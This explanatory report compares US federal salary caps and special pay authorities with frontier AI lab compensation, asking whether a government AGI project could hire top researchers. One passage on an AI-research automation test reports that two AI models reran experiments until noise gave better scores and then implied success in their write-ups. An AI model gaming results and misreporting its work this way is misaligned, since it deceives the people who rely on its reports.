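# The pay gap between frontier AI researchers and US government salary scales

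## What the federal government can pay under the General Schedule

The US federal government pays most of its white-collar employees on a published scale, the General Schedule (GS), which the law caps at $197,200 a year in 2026. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the leading ones pay their average employee more than $1 million a year, mostly in shares. This gap raises the question of whether a Manhattan-style AGI project could hire top researchers at government pay. Such a project would be a government-led and largely secret programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

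The idea has had official backing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in February 2025, as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who use the name do not all picture the same thing. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the original as a classified, military-led effort and would rather copy the Apollo programme, while Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios, in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies. Under Kuiken's version many researchers might never join the federal payroll.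 The usual objection assumes that they would, and it goes like this:

1. The law caps federal pay.
2. Frontier labs pay far more than the cap.
3. No lawful route lets the government match the labs.
4. Researchers would not accept less than the labs pay them.

Therefore a government-run project could not hire the researchers it needs. This argument depends on all four premises. A cap with a wide enough exception would not hinder hiring much, and neither would a pay gap that researchers would accept. The cap is the easiest premise to check because the government publishes its pay rates to the dollar.

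### Grades, steps and locality pay

The General Schedule has 15 grades with ten steps in each. Each job has a set grade, and employees move up the steps mostly by staying in the job. Under the White House schedules for 2026, base pay ranges from $22,584 at GS-1 step 1 to $164,301 at GS-15 step 10. A senior researcher on this scale would probably be at GS-15, where base pay starts at $126,384 and rises by $4,213 with each step.

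Employees in the United States also receive locality pay, which increases their base rate by a percentage that depends on where they work. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sets out this calculation in *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026). The country has 58 locality areas, and the 2026 increases range from 17.06% in places outside any named area to 46.34% around San Francisco and San Jose. The increase in Washington is 33.94%.

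### The salary cap

Here the law steps in. Under 5 U.S.C. 5304(g)(1), a General Schedule salary with locality pay may not exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule (EX), the five-level pay scale for top federal officials. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* lists these rates:

| Executive Schedule level | 2026 rate |
|---|---|
| I | $253,100 |
| II | $228,000 |
| III | $209,600 |
| IV | $197,200 |
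| V | $184,900 |

Congress froze the pay that certain senior political appointees actually receive, at least through January 30, 2026. The official rates still cap pay for employees outside the freeze, as OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told agencies in a memorandum (Kupor (2025), *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*).

A General Schedule salary is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

salary = min(base pay × (1 + locality percentage), EX level IV)

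An employee at GS-15 step 10 in Washington has base pay of $164,301. The 33.94 percent locality payment would bring this to about $220,065, but the cap limits it to $197,200. This removes about $22,865 a year and reduces the effective locality payment to roughly 20 percent.

The pay cap applies to several steps at once. The table below compares GS-15 base pay with salaries in Washington (OPM, *Salary Table 2026-DCB*), the San Francisco Bay Area (OPM, *Salary Table 2026-SF*), and Dallas (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*). An asterisk marks a capped salary.

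| GS-15 step | Base pay | Dallas (27.26%) | Washington (33.94%) | San Francisco (46.34%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $126,384 | $160,836 | $169,279 | $184,950 |
| 2 | $130,597 | $166,198 | $174,922 | $191,116 |
| 3 | $134,810 | $171,559 | $180,565 | $197,200* |
| 4 | $139,023 | $176,921 | $186,207 | $197,200* |
| 5 | $143,236 | $182,282 | $191,850 | $197,200* |
| 6 | $147,449 | $187,644 | $197,200* | $197,200* |
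| 7 | $151,662 | $193,005 | $197,200* | $197,200* |
| 8 | $155,875 | $197,200* | $197,200* | $197,200* |
| 9 | $160,088 | $197,200* | $197,200* | $197,200* |
| 10 | $164,301 | $197,200* | $197,200* | $197,200* |

In Washington, the top five steps of GS-15 all pay the same because of the cap on General Schedule salaries. Around San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the cap applies to eight of the ten GS-15 steps and the top two steps of GS-14. An employee there at GS-14 step 10 could be promoted to GS-15 without getting a raise. Locality pay is meant to bring federal salaries closer to what local private employers pay, so the cap reduces federal pay most in the areas where it is furthest behind. Without the cap, GS-15 step 10 in the Bay Area would pay about $240,400.

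Some career staff sit above the General Schedule. The Senior Executive Service (SES) covers senior career managers, while "senior-level" and "scientific and professional" posts are for experts who do not manage large organisations. The scientific posts seem the best fit for a leading AI researcher. For both groups the 2026 range is $151,661 to $228,000, or only up to $209,600 if the agency lacks a certified system for appraising performance. Neither group gets locality pay, so the ceiling is the same in San Francisco as in Washington, and moving to such a post from the top of GS-15 adds at most $30,800 a year. The move can also bring legal restrictions on what people may do after leaving government, which could matter to a researcher who plans to return to a lab. Kupor reminds agencies in his memorandum that these restrictions apply from a basic pay rate of $197,220, which is $20 above the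 General Schedule cap.

Congress has also passed special pay authorities, laws that let an agency pay certain employees more than the General Schedule allows. The figures here exclude pay under these laws, which belong to the premise about lawful routes.

### The yearly limit on salary plus bonuses

The $197,200 cap applies to salary. A separate provision, 5 U.S.C. 5307, limits the total an employee may receive in a calendar year in salary, bonuses and similar payments. For most employees, the 2026 limit is $253,100, the rate for Executive Schedule level I. For SES members and for senior-level and scientific staff whose agency has a certified appraisal system, it is $292,300, the Vice President's official salary.

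A GS-15 employee at the salary cap could in principle collect another $55,900 in a year, and a scientist on $228,000 another $64,300. These are ceilings, and an agency would still have to find the money and a legal ground for each payment. But comparing a lab's total compensation (salary, bonus and the yearly value of shares) with $197,200 alone would understate what the government can pay. The fairer figure for the best-placed scientist under the ordinary rules is $292,300.

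Overtime will not add much, because an employee can ordinarily receive overtime and similar premium pay only until total pay for the two-week period reaches the local rate for GS-15 step 10 or the Executive Schedule level V rate, whichever is higher. In Washington, salaries from GS-15 step 6 upward already equal that limit. In an emergency or for mission-critical work, an agency may apply the limit to the whole year's pay instead. This helps employees whose overtime is concentrated in a few pay periods, but not those whose salaries already equal the limit.

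### Benefits, and how federal pay compares

Federal jobs offer most staff good benefits. The latest full comparison, the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024), found that benefits for all federal civilian employees cost the government 43 percent more per hour worked than large private employers spend on benefits for similar workers. Most of the difference comes from retirement benefits. Federal employees still earn a pension based on salary and years of service, on top of a savings plan, whereas many large companies have dropped pensions. Qualified federal retirees also get subsidised health insurance.

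The advantage shrinks as education rises, and for people with a doctorate or a professional degree, such as one in law or medicine, it disappears:

| Average per hour, 2022 | Federal | Private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree: wages | $51.40 | $61.80 | -17% |
| Master's degree: benefits | $33.50 | $26.20 | +28% |
| Master's degree: total | $84.90 | $88.00 | -4% |
| Doctorate or professional degree: wages | $62.30 | $87.40 | -29% |
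| Doctorate or professional degree: benefits | $35.10 | $35.00 | +1% |
| Doctorate or professional degree: total | $97.40 | $122.30 | -22% |

Over a working year of about 2,000 hours, benefits for the most educated group cost the federal government about $70,000, and the shortfall in total compensation is about $50,000. A researcher might value the benefits at less than $70,000, since CBO cites evidence that workers would pay only a small part of the cost of a pension increase to get it. The pension also rewards long service, so someone who joined for a three-year project would receive little from it.

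CBO based these numbers on wages from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, and compared federal employees with private-sector workers at firms of at least 1,000 people. It adjusted for occupation, years of experience, location and demographic traits, and reported the results by level of education. It could not adjust for talent or drive. The sample also contains only 1,155 federal workers. About a tenth of the federal workforce holds a doctorate or professional degree, so the 29 percent wage gap for that group may be based on little more than a hundred federal employees.

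A stronger reason not to treat the 22 percent as the gap for AI researchers is that CBO left out stock options. It did so because the benefits it omitted cost less on average than the ones it counted, which is reasonable for the economy as a whole but badly wrong for companies that pay mostly in shares. Another reason is that the figure is an average, and federal pay falls furthest behind at the top. Among people with a doctorate or professional degree, low earners make more in government than similar people outside it, but at the 90th percentile private wages are much higher. CBO suggests that the constraints of federal pay systems may explain the narrow spread of federal wages.

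The Federal Salary Council, which advises on locality pay, found that federal employees in 2024 earned 24.72 percent less than people in similar private jobs (Government Executive 2025), whereas CBO put the average wage shortfall at 10 percent for 2022. The estimates cover different years and use different methods, since the council compares similar jobs while CBO compares similar workers. CBO's concern about matching jobs is that federal workers rise to a given position sooner, so a private worker in the "same" job may have more experience. The dispute hardly matters here because neither method was designed to isolate the few people whom frontier labs compete for.

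### Pay in 2027

The cap will probably not change in January. On August 26, 2026, President Trump sent Congress a plan that freezes General Schedule base and locality pay at 2026 levels, according to OPM's *2027 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel*. Law enforcement staff would get 3.8 percent more through special salary rates, which OPM can set where agencies struggle to recruit. Those rates are also capped at $197,200.

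Without such a plan, a formula in a 1990 law would have taken effect. In his letter, quoted by MeriTalk, Trump put the automatic increases at 3.1 percent for base pay and an average of 20.6 percent for locality pay, with the locality increase costing $26 billion in the first year. He also wrote that the freeze will not harm the government's ability to recruit and retain good people, according to FedManager's *President Trump Proposes 2027 Federal Pay Freeze, 3.8% Raise for Law Enforcement*. CBO's figures make that hard to believe for the most educated staff. Their pay had already fallen further behind private-sector pay since 2011–2015, mainly because across-the-board federal raises trailed private wage growth.

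Congress can still overrule the President, as it did all three times that Trump proposed a freeze in his first term. In August, Government Executive (2026) noted that the House spending bill did not mention civilian pay, which in effect accepts the planned freeze. Members of both parties then asked their leaders for a raise of at least 3.8 percent for all civilian employees (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers call on leadership to override Trump's planned pay freeze*). By November 19, unions wanted the same raise in the next funding deal (Wagner, 2026, *Unions call for 3.8% pay raise as part of funding deal*), and the administration was still signalling a freeze.

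A raise would make little difference to a researcher at the cap. Higher locality percentages add nothing to a salary already at $197,200; only an increase in the Executive Schedule does. In 2026 that schedule rose 1.0 percent, the same as base pay. If it also matched a 3.8 percent raise, the cap would rise by $7,500 to about $204,700.

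## What frontier labs pay, and why

Frontier labs pay several times the $197,200 cap, but the multiple depends on what one counts. An engineer might join a lab on a salary of $300,000, with $2 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years. At the share price on the grant date, total compensation is $800,000 a year. The lab records a slightly higher cost because it also pays for benefits and payroll taxes. If the share price triples, the engineer's stake is worth $6 million. Journalists use "pay" for salary, total compensation, employer cost and the value of a stake, and the most striking figures are usually stakes or offers.

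### Salary and total compensation

Most of the pay gap comes from stock, which a government cannot issue, while the gap in salary alone is modest. Pin, a recruiting company, summarised data as of May 2026 from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. OpenAI software engineers at level 5 had a base salary of $336,000, 1.7 times the federal cap. They also received $774,000 a year in stock, and their total pay was about $1.15 million. Senior engineers at the top of the band made at least $1.28 million. At Anthropic, senior software engineers reported $316,000 in salary and $247,000 in stock, and the median total was $600,000.

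A copy of Anthropic's Levels.fyi page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 lists pay ranging from $198,588 for trust and safety staff to $759,413 for software engineers. Even the lowest figure is $1,388 above the General Schedule cap.

These numbers are rough. Levels.fyi relies on volunteers, and a company with a few thousand employees may have only a handful of reports for a given level, so one or two entries can shift the result. Employees of unlisted labs also have to value their stock at the price from a past funding round. The figures mostly describe software engineers, and Pin notes that research scientists earn more. Levels.fyi is even less useful for Google DeepMind and Meta, because a pay level at Google or Meta also covers engineers who work on advertising or phones.

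### What the average employee costs

Company accounts cover all employees, not just those who volunteer their pay. OpenAI's stock compensation, which excludes salary, averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. After adjusting for inflation, that is about six times what Google paid in stock before it went public. British accounts also show high pay, with OpenAI's London staff receiving an average of £2.3 million each, according to LADbible's *OpenAI London employees get an average of £2.3m per person each year* (2026).

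The best recent figure is Anthropic's, because it comes from a prospectus. The company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates that this was $106,920 per employee a month. Over a year, that comes to about $1.28 million. The calculation matches the end-of-September headcount of 5,300. If Anthropic was still hiring during the quarter, its average headcount was lower and the true cost per employee was a little higher.

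The average cost of $1.28 million is higher than the $600,000 median on Levels.fyi because a few very large packages raise an average but not a median, and because accounts include costs that employees don't think of as pay. The average also covers lawyers and salespeople, so it probably understates what a researcher costs. It also leaves out any later rise in the share price, because companies generally have to value a share grant at its price on the day of the grant.

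### What employees' shares are worth

That later rise has been enormous at Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Its staff held options on about 1.77 billion shares and another 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which convert to shares as employees complete their service. At the listing price, the two pools come to $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of the 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

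The typical Anthropic employee almost certainly has much less than the average of over $40 million. The total behind that average is before tax and includes about $85 billion of stock units that had not vested. More important, early staff probably hold most of the rest. Companies usually set an option's exercise price, the amount an employee pays to buy the share, at the share's value on the day of the grant. The average exercise price at Anthropic is $2.91, so most of the options must date from when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value, and options make up 63 percent of the pool. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. If those 400 held $250 million each, the other 4,900 employees would average about $27 million, and recent hires would have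 far less. The prospectus gives only totals, so outsiders cannot calculate a median.

The total also changes quickly with the share price. Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78. On the first day of trading, the shares reached $115.10. The same awards are worth $196 billion at $70 a share and $322 billion at $115.10.

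A lab founder's wealth can far exceed their annual pay. Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, Dario Amodei, made $18 million in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026), while Fore puts each co-founder's fortune after the listing at about $19.9 billion.

### Meta's offers in 2025

The largest pay figures in the debate come from Meta, and nearly all of them are for offers that unnamed sources described to journalists. After its Llama 4 model got a tepid reception, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recruited from a personal list of targets. Fortune (2025) reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. The offers included large cash bonuses and compensation for shares that recruits would lose by leaving their employer, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review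 of the year's hiring from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Reports put Meta's signing bonuses at up to $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making offers to researchers, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real and called them cheap next to the value at stake. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number combined different kinds of pay, according to the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Both sides could be right, since a package can exceed $100 million in its first year without including a signing bonus of that size.

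The best-known case is Matt Deitke, who was 24 and had co-founded the Seattle start-up Vercept. The New York Times reported that he turned down $125 million from Meta, met Zuckerberg, and then accepted about $250 million over four years, with perhaps $100 million of it in the first year (Asianet Newsable relayed the terms). According to IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*, the newspaper relied on two people close to the talks, and the package was worth "up to" $250 million in stock and cash. Vercept's chief executive, Kiana Ehsani, wrote that "comp rumors are true", which supports the general scale but not the exact number. Deitke told GeekWire that he was joining for the team, the resources and the chance to reach Meta's users.

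Meta made a still larger offer to Andrew Tulloch, who had worked there for 11 years before leaving for OpenAI and then co-founding Thinking Machines Lab. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal, reports that he refused the offer and that its $1.5 billion value assumed the highest bonuses and a very strong share price. He joined Meta some months later for an undisclosed sum. Pin lists him as having joined on a deal worth roughly $1.5 billion over six years, but since he reportedly refused that offer, the figure is not evidence of what he earned.

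Ruoming Pang, who had overseen AI models at Apple, also accepted an offer, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Apple declined to match it. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung joined from OpenAI.

High pay did less to keep researchers than to attract them. Tulloch announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta after about a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his departure until the company launched its Muse assistant, and that his reasons for leaving are unclear. Seerning cites data from People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. OpenAI responded to the poaching with more stock, faster vesting and retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Even a government project that matched Meta's offers might lose its recruits within a year or two.

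### How lab pay compares with the federal limits

The table divides each yearly figure by the $197,200 salary cap and by $292,300, the highest ordinary limit on salary plus bonuses.

| Measure | Per year | Multiple of $197,200 | Multiple of $292,300 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, median total compensation | $600,000 | 3.0 | 2.1 | Self-reported |
| OpenAI, level 5 engineer | $1.15 million | 5.8 | 3.9 | Self-reported |
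| Anthropic, average cost per employee | $1.28 million | 6.5 | 4.4 | Prospectus |
| OpenAI, average stock compensation, 2025 | $1.5 million | 7.6 | 5.1 | Press report |
| Deitke's package, averaged over four years | $62.5 million | 317 | 214 | Reported offer |

Ordinary lab staff earn between two and eight times the federal pay limit. A small number of star researchers may earn hundreds of times the limit, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

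### Why a few researchers earn so much more

An AI researcher who earns fifty times as much as a colleague may be only slightly better at the job, according to *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The paper applies the economist Sherwin Rosen's idea of the "superstar effect". Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market and hiring more people does not make up for lower quality. Actors meet both conditions better than truck drivers do, and an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for the job, compared with 1.4 times for a truck driver.

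AI research meets both conditions too. A lab serves all its users with a handful of models, so one improvement reaches them all. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Kabir. A researcher whose ideas raised that by 1 percent would have added $332 million, more than Deitke's reported four-year package.

Several very good researchers are a poor substitute for one superstar because labs have limited computing power. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, while a very good researcher gets useful insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much if they all learn from the same two experiments.

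Competition raises pay further. If winning the race to build AGI were worth $10 trillion, then raising a lab's chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million. Seerning argues that a company offers what it would lose if a rival hired the person. On this view, labs pay the premium because researchers are the current bottleneck in the race, and it would shrink if the race ended or the bottleneck moved.

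It is hard to say how much of the pay gap the superstar effect explains. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality. Top researchers also manage teams and know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, which could explain some of their pay. They may also be much more productive than other researchers. If research depends on many skills whose effects multiply, someone 20 percent better at each of ten skills is about six times as productive.

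How many such people would a government project need? Probably not hundreds. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which the value of each additional researcher of the same quality falls exponentially. Suppose that each one finds a fixed share *p* of the ideas that remain. The *n*th researcher then adds

p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

If *p*, the chance that one researcher finds a given idea, is 20 percent, the first researcher finds 20 percent of the ideas, the second adds 16 percent, and the tenth adds less than 3 percent. The model assumes that researchers search independently. If they coordinate or think differently, the value of extra people falls more slowly. Even fifty people at Deitke's reported rate would cost about $3.1 billion a year, less than Anthropic spends on its staff in two quarters. A national programme could afford that if the law allowed it.

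If Epoch AI is right that the next-best researchers are nearly as good as the stars, a project that hired them instead would lose much less than the pay gap suggests. But a small edge matters most in a race, and winning a race is the main reason people give for a Manhattan-style project. The next-best researchers also already work at labs where the average employee costs 6.5 times the federal cap, so hiring them would reduce the pay problem but not solve it.

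### Whether AI will replace the researchers

Another objection is that AI will soon do the research itself, so a project could buy computing power instead of hiring people. Epoch AI tested whether AI can do such research, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers chose a recent human-invented training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two AI models that had never seen the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

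Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent after the researchers adjusted for time and excluded gains from rerunning near-identical experiments. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran experiments until random variation produced a better score, then implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded, so a human would have to check everything they submitted. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that already knew of the human method, scored higher but still did not match it.

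This is one test using one method, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast. There is also strong evidence on the other side. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

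The two findings are compatible because AI can double a lab's pace by writing code and running experiments while people still decide what to try. METR's other work suggests that AI is still weak at these decisions. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Under those conditions, automation makes the best researchers more valuable because each can direct more work. Epoch AI expects their pay to rise for this reason.

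Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that its model Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If so, a government project might need far fewer star researchers by the time it was fully staffed, but it would need access to the models doing the research, which belong to the labs.

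## Lawful ways for the government to pay more

Several special pay authorities let agencies exceed the General Schedule cap, and one has no fixed upper limit. But these authorities cover few posts, and agencies have hardly used some of them. The government can also pay for people's work without employing them, which is how it staffed Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory.

### Special pay authorities

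| Authority | Ceiling in 2026 | Posts allowed | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special rates (5 U.S.C. 5305) | $197,200 | No limit | Various jobs, including law enforcement |
| Critical position pay (5 U.S.C. 5377) | $253,100, or more with special approval | 800 | 25 people in 2025 |
| Recruitment and retention incentives (5 U.S.C. 5753 and 5754) | $253,100 in total, or $292,300 for some senior staff | No limit | Unclear |
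| Defense Department highly qualified experts (5 U.S.C. 9903) | $292,300 in total | 2,500 | Unclear |
| Scientific hiring authority (10 U.S.C. 4092) | $438,450 | 140 at DARPA, 110 in four other offices | Unclear |
| Homeland Security cyber talent system | $292,300, or more in limited circumstances | No fixed number | Several hundred hires since 2021 |

Special rates would not help a senior AI researcher, because they stop at the ordinary $197,200 cap. The Commerce Department uses broad pay bands instead of grades, but these have the same cap. Its *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) divide Alaska's top band into five intervals, and the last two both start and end at $197,200.

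Critical position pay is more promising. It is for posts that need "expertise of an extremely high level" and are critical to an important mission. The default ceiling is $253,100. Above that, the U.S. Code requires the President's written approval but sets no maximum. An executive order delegated this approval to OPM's director in 2006, but OPM's regulations kept requiring the President's signature for another twenty years. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) removed that requirement in August, along with a "rare circumstances" test that the regulations had never defined.

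Agencies have made little use of critical position pay authority. In 2025 they had permission to use it for 65 posts but reported paying only 25 people under it. The one large expansion was for work other than AI research. In May 2026 the White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce* allowed salaries of up to $400,000 in up to 400 posts for investment, engineering, financial and legal specialists who will help secure critical minerals and other supplies. Northey (2026), in *Trump ups ante for recruiting feds who can secure critical minerals*, expected the government to have trouble recruiting from Wall Street even at that salary.

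Those 400 posts and the 65 from 2025 count towards the limit of 800, which leaves about 335. In principle, OPM's director could approve a salary of $1.28 million, Anthropic's average cost per employee, for each of the remaining posts. The hiring agency would have to show what comparable jobs pay, that it had failed to recruit at lower rates, and that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified. The first would be easy to show, given what labs pay. The agency would also need the money in its own budget, according to *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026). The recruit would get no locality pay, and could not appeal a later salary cut if the agency had warned them that the rate was temporary.

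Recruitment incentives are subject to the yearly limit on total pay. For a hard-to-fill AI post, an agency can offer a new employee up to 25 percent of basic pay for each year of a service agreement, for up to four years, HR Dive reported. Since February 2026, agencies have been able to waive the 25 percent limit without OPM approval, according to Government Executive. PolicyRisk's *Uncle Sam Loosens Purse Strings* puts the maximum with a waiver at 50 percent a year and 100 percent of one year's pay overall.

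The waiver achieves little for someone at the salary cap. On a salary of $197,200, the ordinary incentive is $49,300, which brings the year's total to $246,500. Doubling the incentive would raise the total to $295,800, but the yearly limit is $253,100, so the employee would receive only $6,600 more that year. Retention incentives for existing staff face the same limit.

The Defense Department has the most posts to offer. It can hire 2,500 "highly qualified experts" from outside government for up to five years, or six with an extension. That is enough for a large research project, but the U.S. Code bars extra payments once an expert's total pay reaches the Vice President's salary of $292,300, less than a quarter of Anthropic's average cost.

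The highest fixed pay ceiling is in the U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering*, which lets DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, pay up to 150 percent of the Vice President's salary, or $438,450, in 140 posts. Appointments last up to four years, with a possible two-year extension. Four other defence offices can pay as much in another 110 posts.

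Congress has been loosening this authority. Until December 2024, the law reserved its top rate, then 150 percent of Executive Schedule level I, for five posts at DARPA and five at the Space Development Agency. But a separate allotment of five posts for the Pentagon's AI chief expired that month.

The Homeland Security cyber talent system suggests that raising pay ceilings is not enough on its own. Congress authorised the system in 2014, but the department did not launch it until 2021. It sets pay by skill instead of grade, normally up to the Vice President's salary, and allows more in limited circumstances, according to FCW's *DHS stands up new excepted service for cyber talent* (2021). The first hire took six months. ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* later reported 345 job offers and 189 staff. The department had expected about 2,000 hires, but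 its inspector general found only several hundred, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

### Short-term routes

A project might instead hire researchers temporarily. OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists into government for about two years, with advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (Kupor 2026) reports that the program had hired about 200 people across more than 20 agencies by June 2026.

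Those salaries fit under the ordinary caps, but recruits can take leave from a company, become full-time federal employees and keep their deferred compensation. For someone whom a lab pays mostly in shares, this could be worth far more than the federal salary if the lab lets the shares keep vesting. Conflict-of-interest law may restrict what the person can work on. By June, only one technologist had come directly from a partner company.

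Exchange programmes let an outside employer lend its staff to the government. The main one, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows loans of up to two years, extendable by two more, and lets the agency and the employer share the cost. It covers universities and nonprofits but not for-profit companies, which rules out the frontier labs, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) points out. A Defense Department programme under 10 U.S.C. 1599g accepts company staff, for three months to two years at first and up to four years in total. The company keeps paying them and may not bill the government for their pay.

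A researcher on such a loan would lose no pay, but the lab would be giving away the time of someone it may have spent millions to recruit. The Institute for Law & AI expects companies to resist lending experts in a crisis, when they most need those experts themselves.

Special government employees work part-time, for no more than 130 days in any 365, and can usually keep their main job. Someone paid at the General Schedule cap would earn a little under $100,000 for 130 days' work. Many serve as experts or consultants, who may not do the work of regular employees, so the arrangement suits advising on a project better than training its models.

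In June 2026 the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* gave OPM 120 days to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reads this as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently hire the AI talent it would need in a crisis (*America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent*). That reading may be too strong, since the memorandum also tells agencies to use their special pay authorities to hire AI staff.

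None of these routes is quick. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year. Only US citizens can obtain these clearances, so many AI researchers are ineligible regardless of pay.

### Los Alamos and the national laboratories

Most civilian scientists at Los Alamos worked for the University of California rather than the federal government. The Army had planned to make them officers, but several physicists objected, among them Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher. In 1943 the university agreed to run the laboratory under a contract instead. The Army owned the site and reimbursed the university's costs, while the university paid the scientists salaries based largely on their previous pay.

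The contract kept the scientists outside the civil service, but the salaries paid under it never had to beat offers from an industry. Most of the senior physicists came from universities, and no company was offering them very high pay to build a bomb.

The Energy Department still works this way. Contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories and employ the scientists there. The University of California still helps run Los Alamos, along with the research nonprofit Battelle and the Texas A&M University System. The General Schedule does not cover the contractors' employees, so a new AGI laboratory on the same model could pay above the $197,200 cap.

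Pay through a contractor would face a different limit. Under 41 U.S.C. 4304(a)(16), the government will not reimburse a contractor for one employee's pay above a set amount. Congress set the cap at $487,000 in 2013, and yearly adjustments had raised it to about $671,000 by 2025. A contractor may pay more but must cover the difference itself. If 1,000 researchers earned $1.28 million each, the difference would be about $609 million a year. A university could hardly absorb that, though a frontier lab might if it wanted the work badly enough.

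The same law lets the head of an agency make "narrowly targeted exceptions" for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills the agency needs. AI researchers seem to qualify, but the agency's lawyers would have to decide whether an exception for 1,000 people is still narrow. Federal contracting rules also bar reimbursement of pay that depends on later changes in a company's share price, so the government could reimburse a share grant at its original value but not the later gains that make lab employees rich.

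### Leaving researchers on a lab's payroll

The simplest way for the government to match lab pay is to contract with the labs, which would go on paying their researchers. The government would buy a model or a programme of research at an agreed price, and the researchers would keep their salaries, shares and colleagues. Kuiken described something close to this when he said that a Manhattan-style project would run through contracts with AI companies. The Defense Department set a small precedent in 2025, when it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July.

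The limit on contractor pay matters when the government reimburses costs. When it buys a commercial service at a fixed price, it generally does not examine the seller's salaries.

When the government contracts with a lab, it gives up control. The lab decides who works on the project and can move its best people to a more profitable product. The White House memorandum on AI in national security tries to limit one part of this risk. It tells agencies to make sure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge. It also lets agencies develop AI themselves where security needs rule out a commercial product.

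A contract could require cleared staff and a government site instead of a lab's ordinary offices. Los Alamos, for example, was secret even though a contractor ran it. But as the government takes more control of the work, the job becomes less like the one the researchers chose.

### Whether money or law is the constraint

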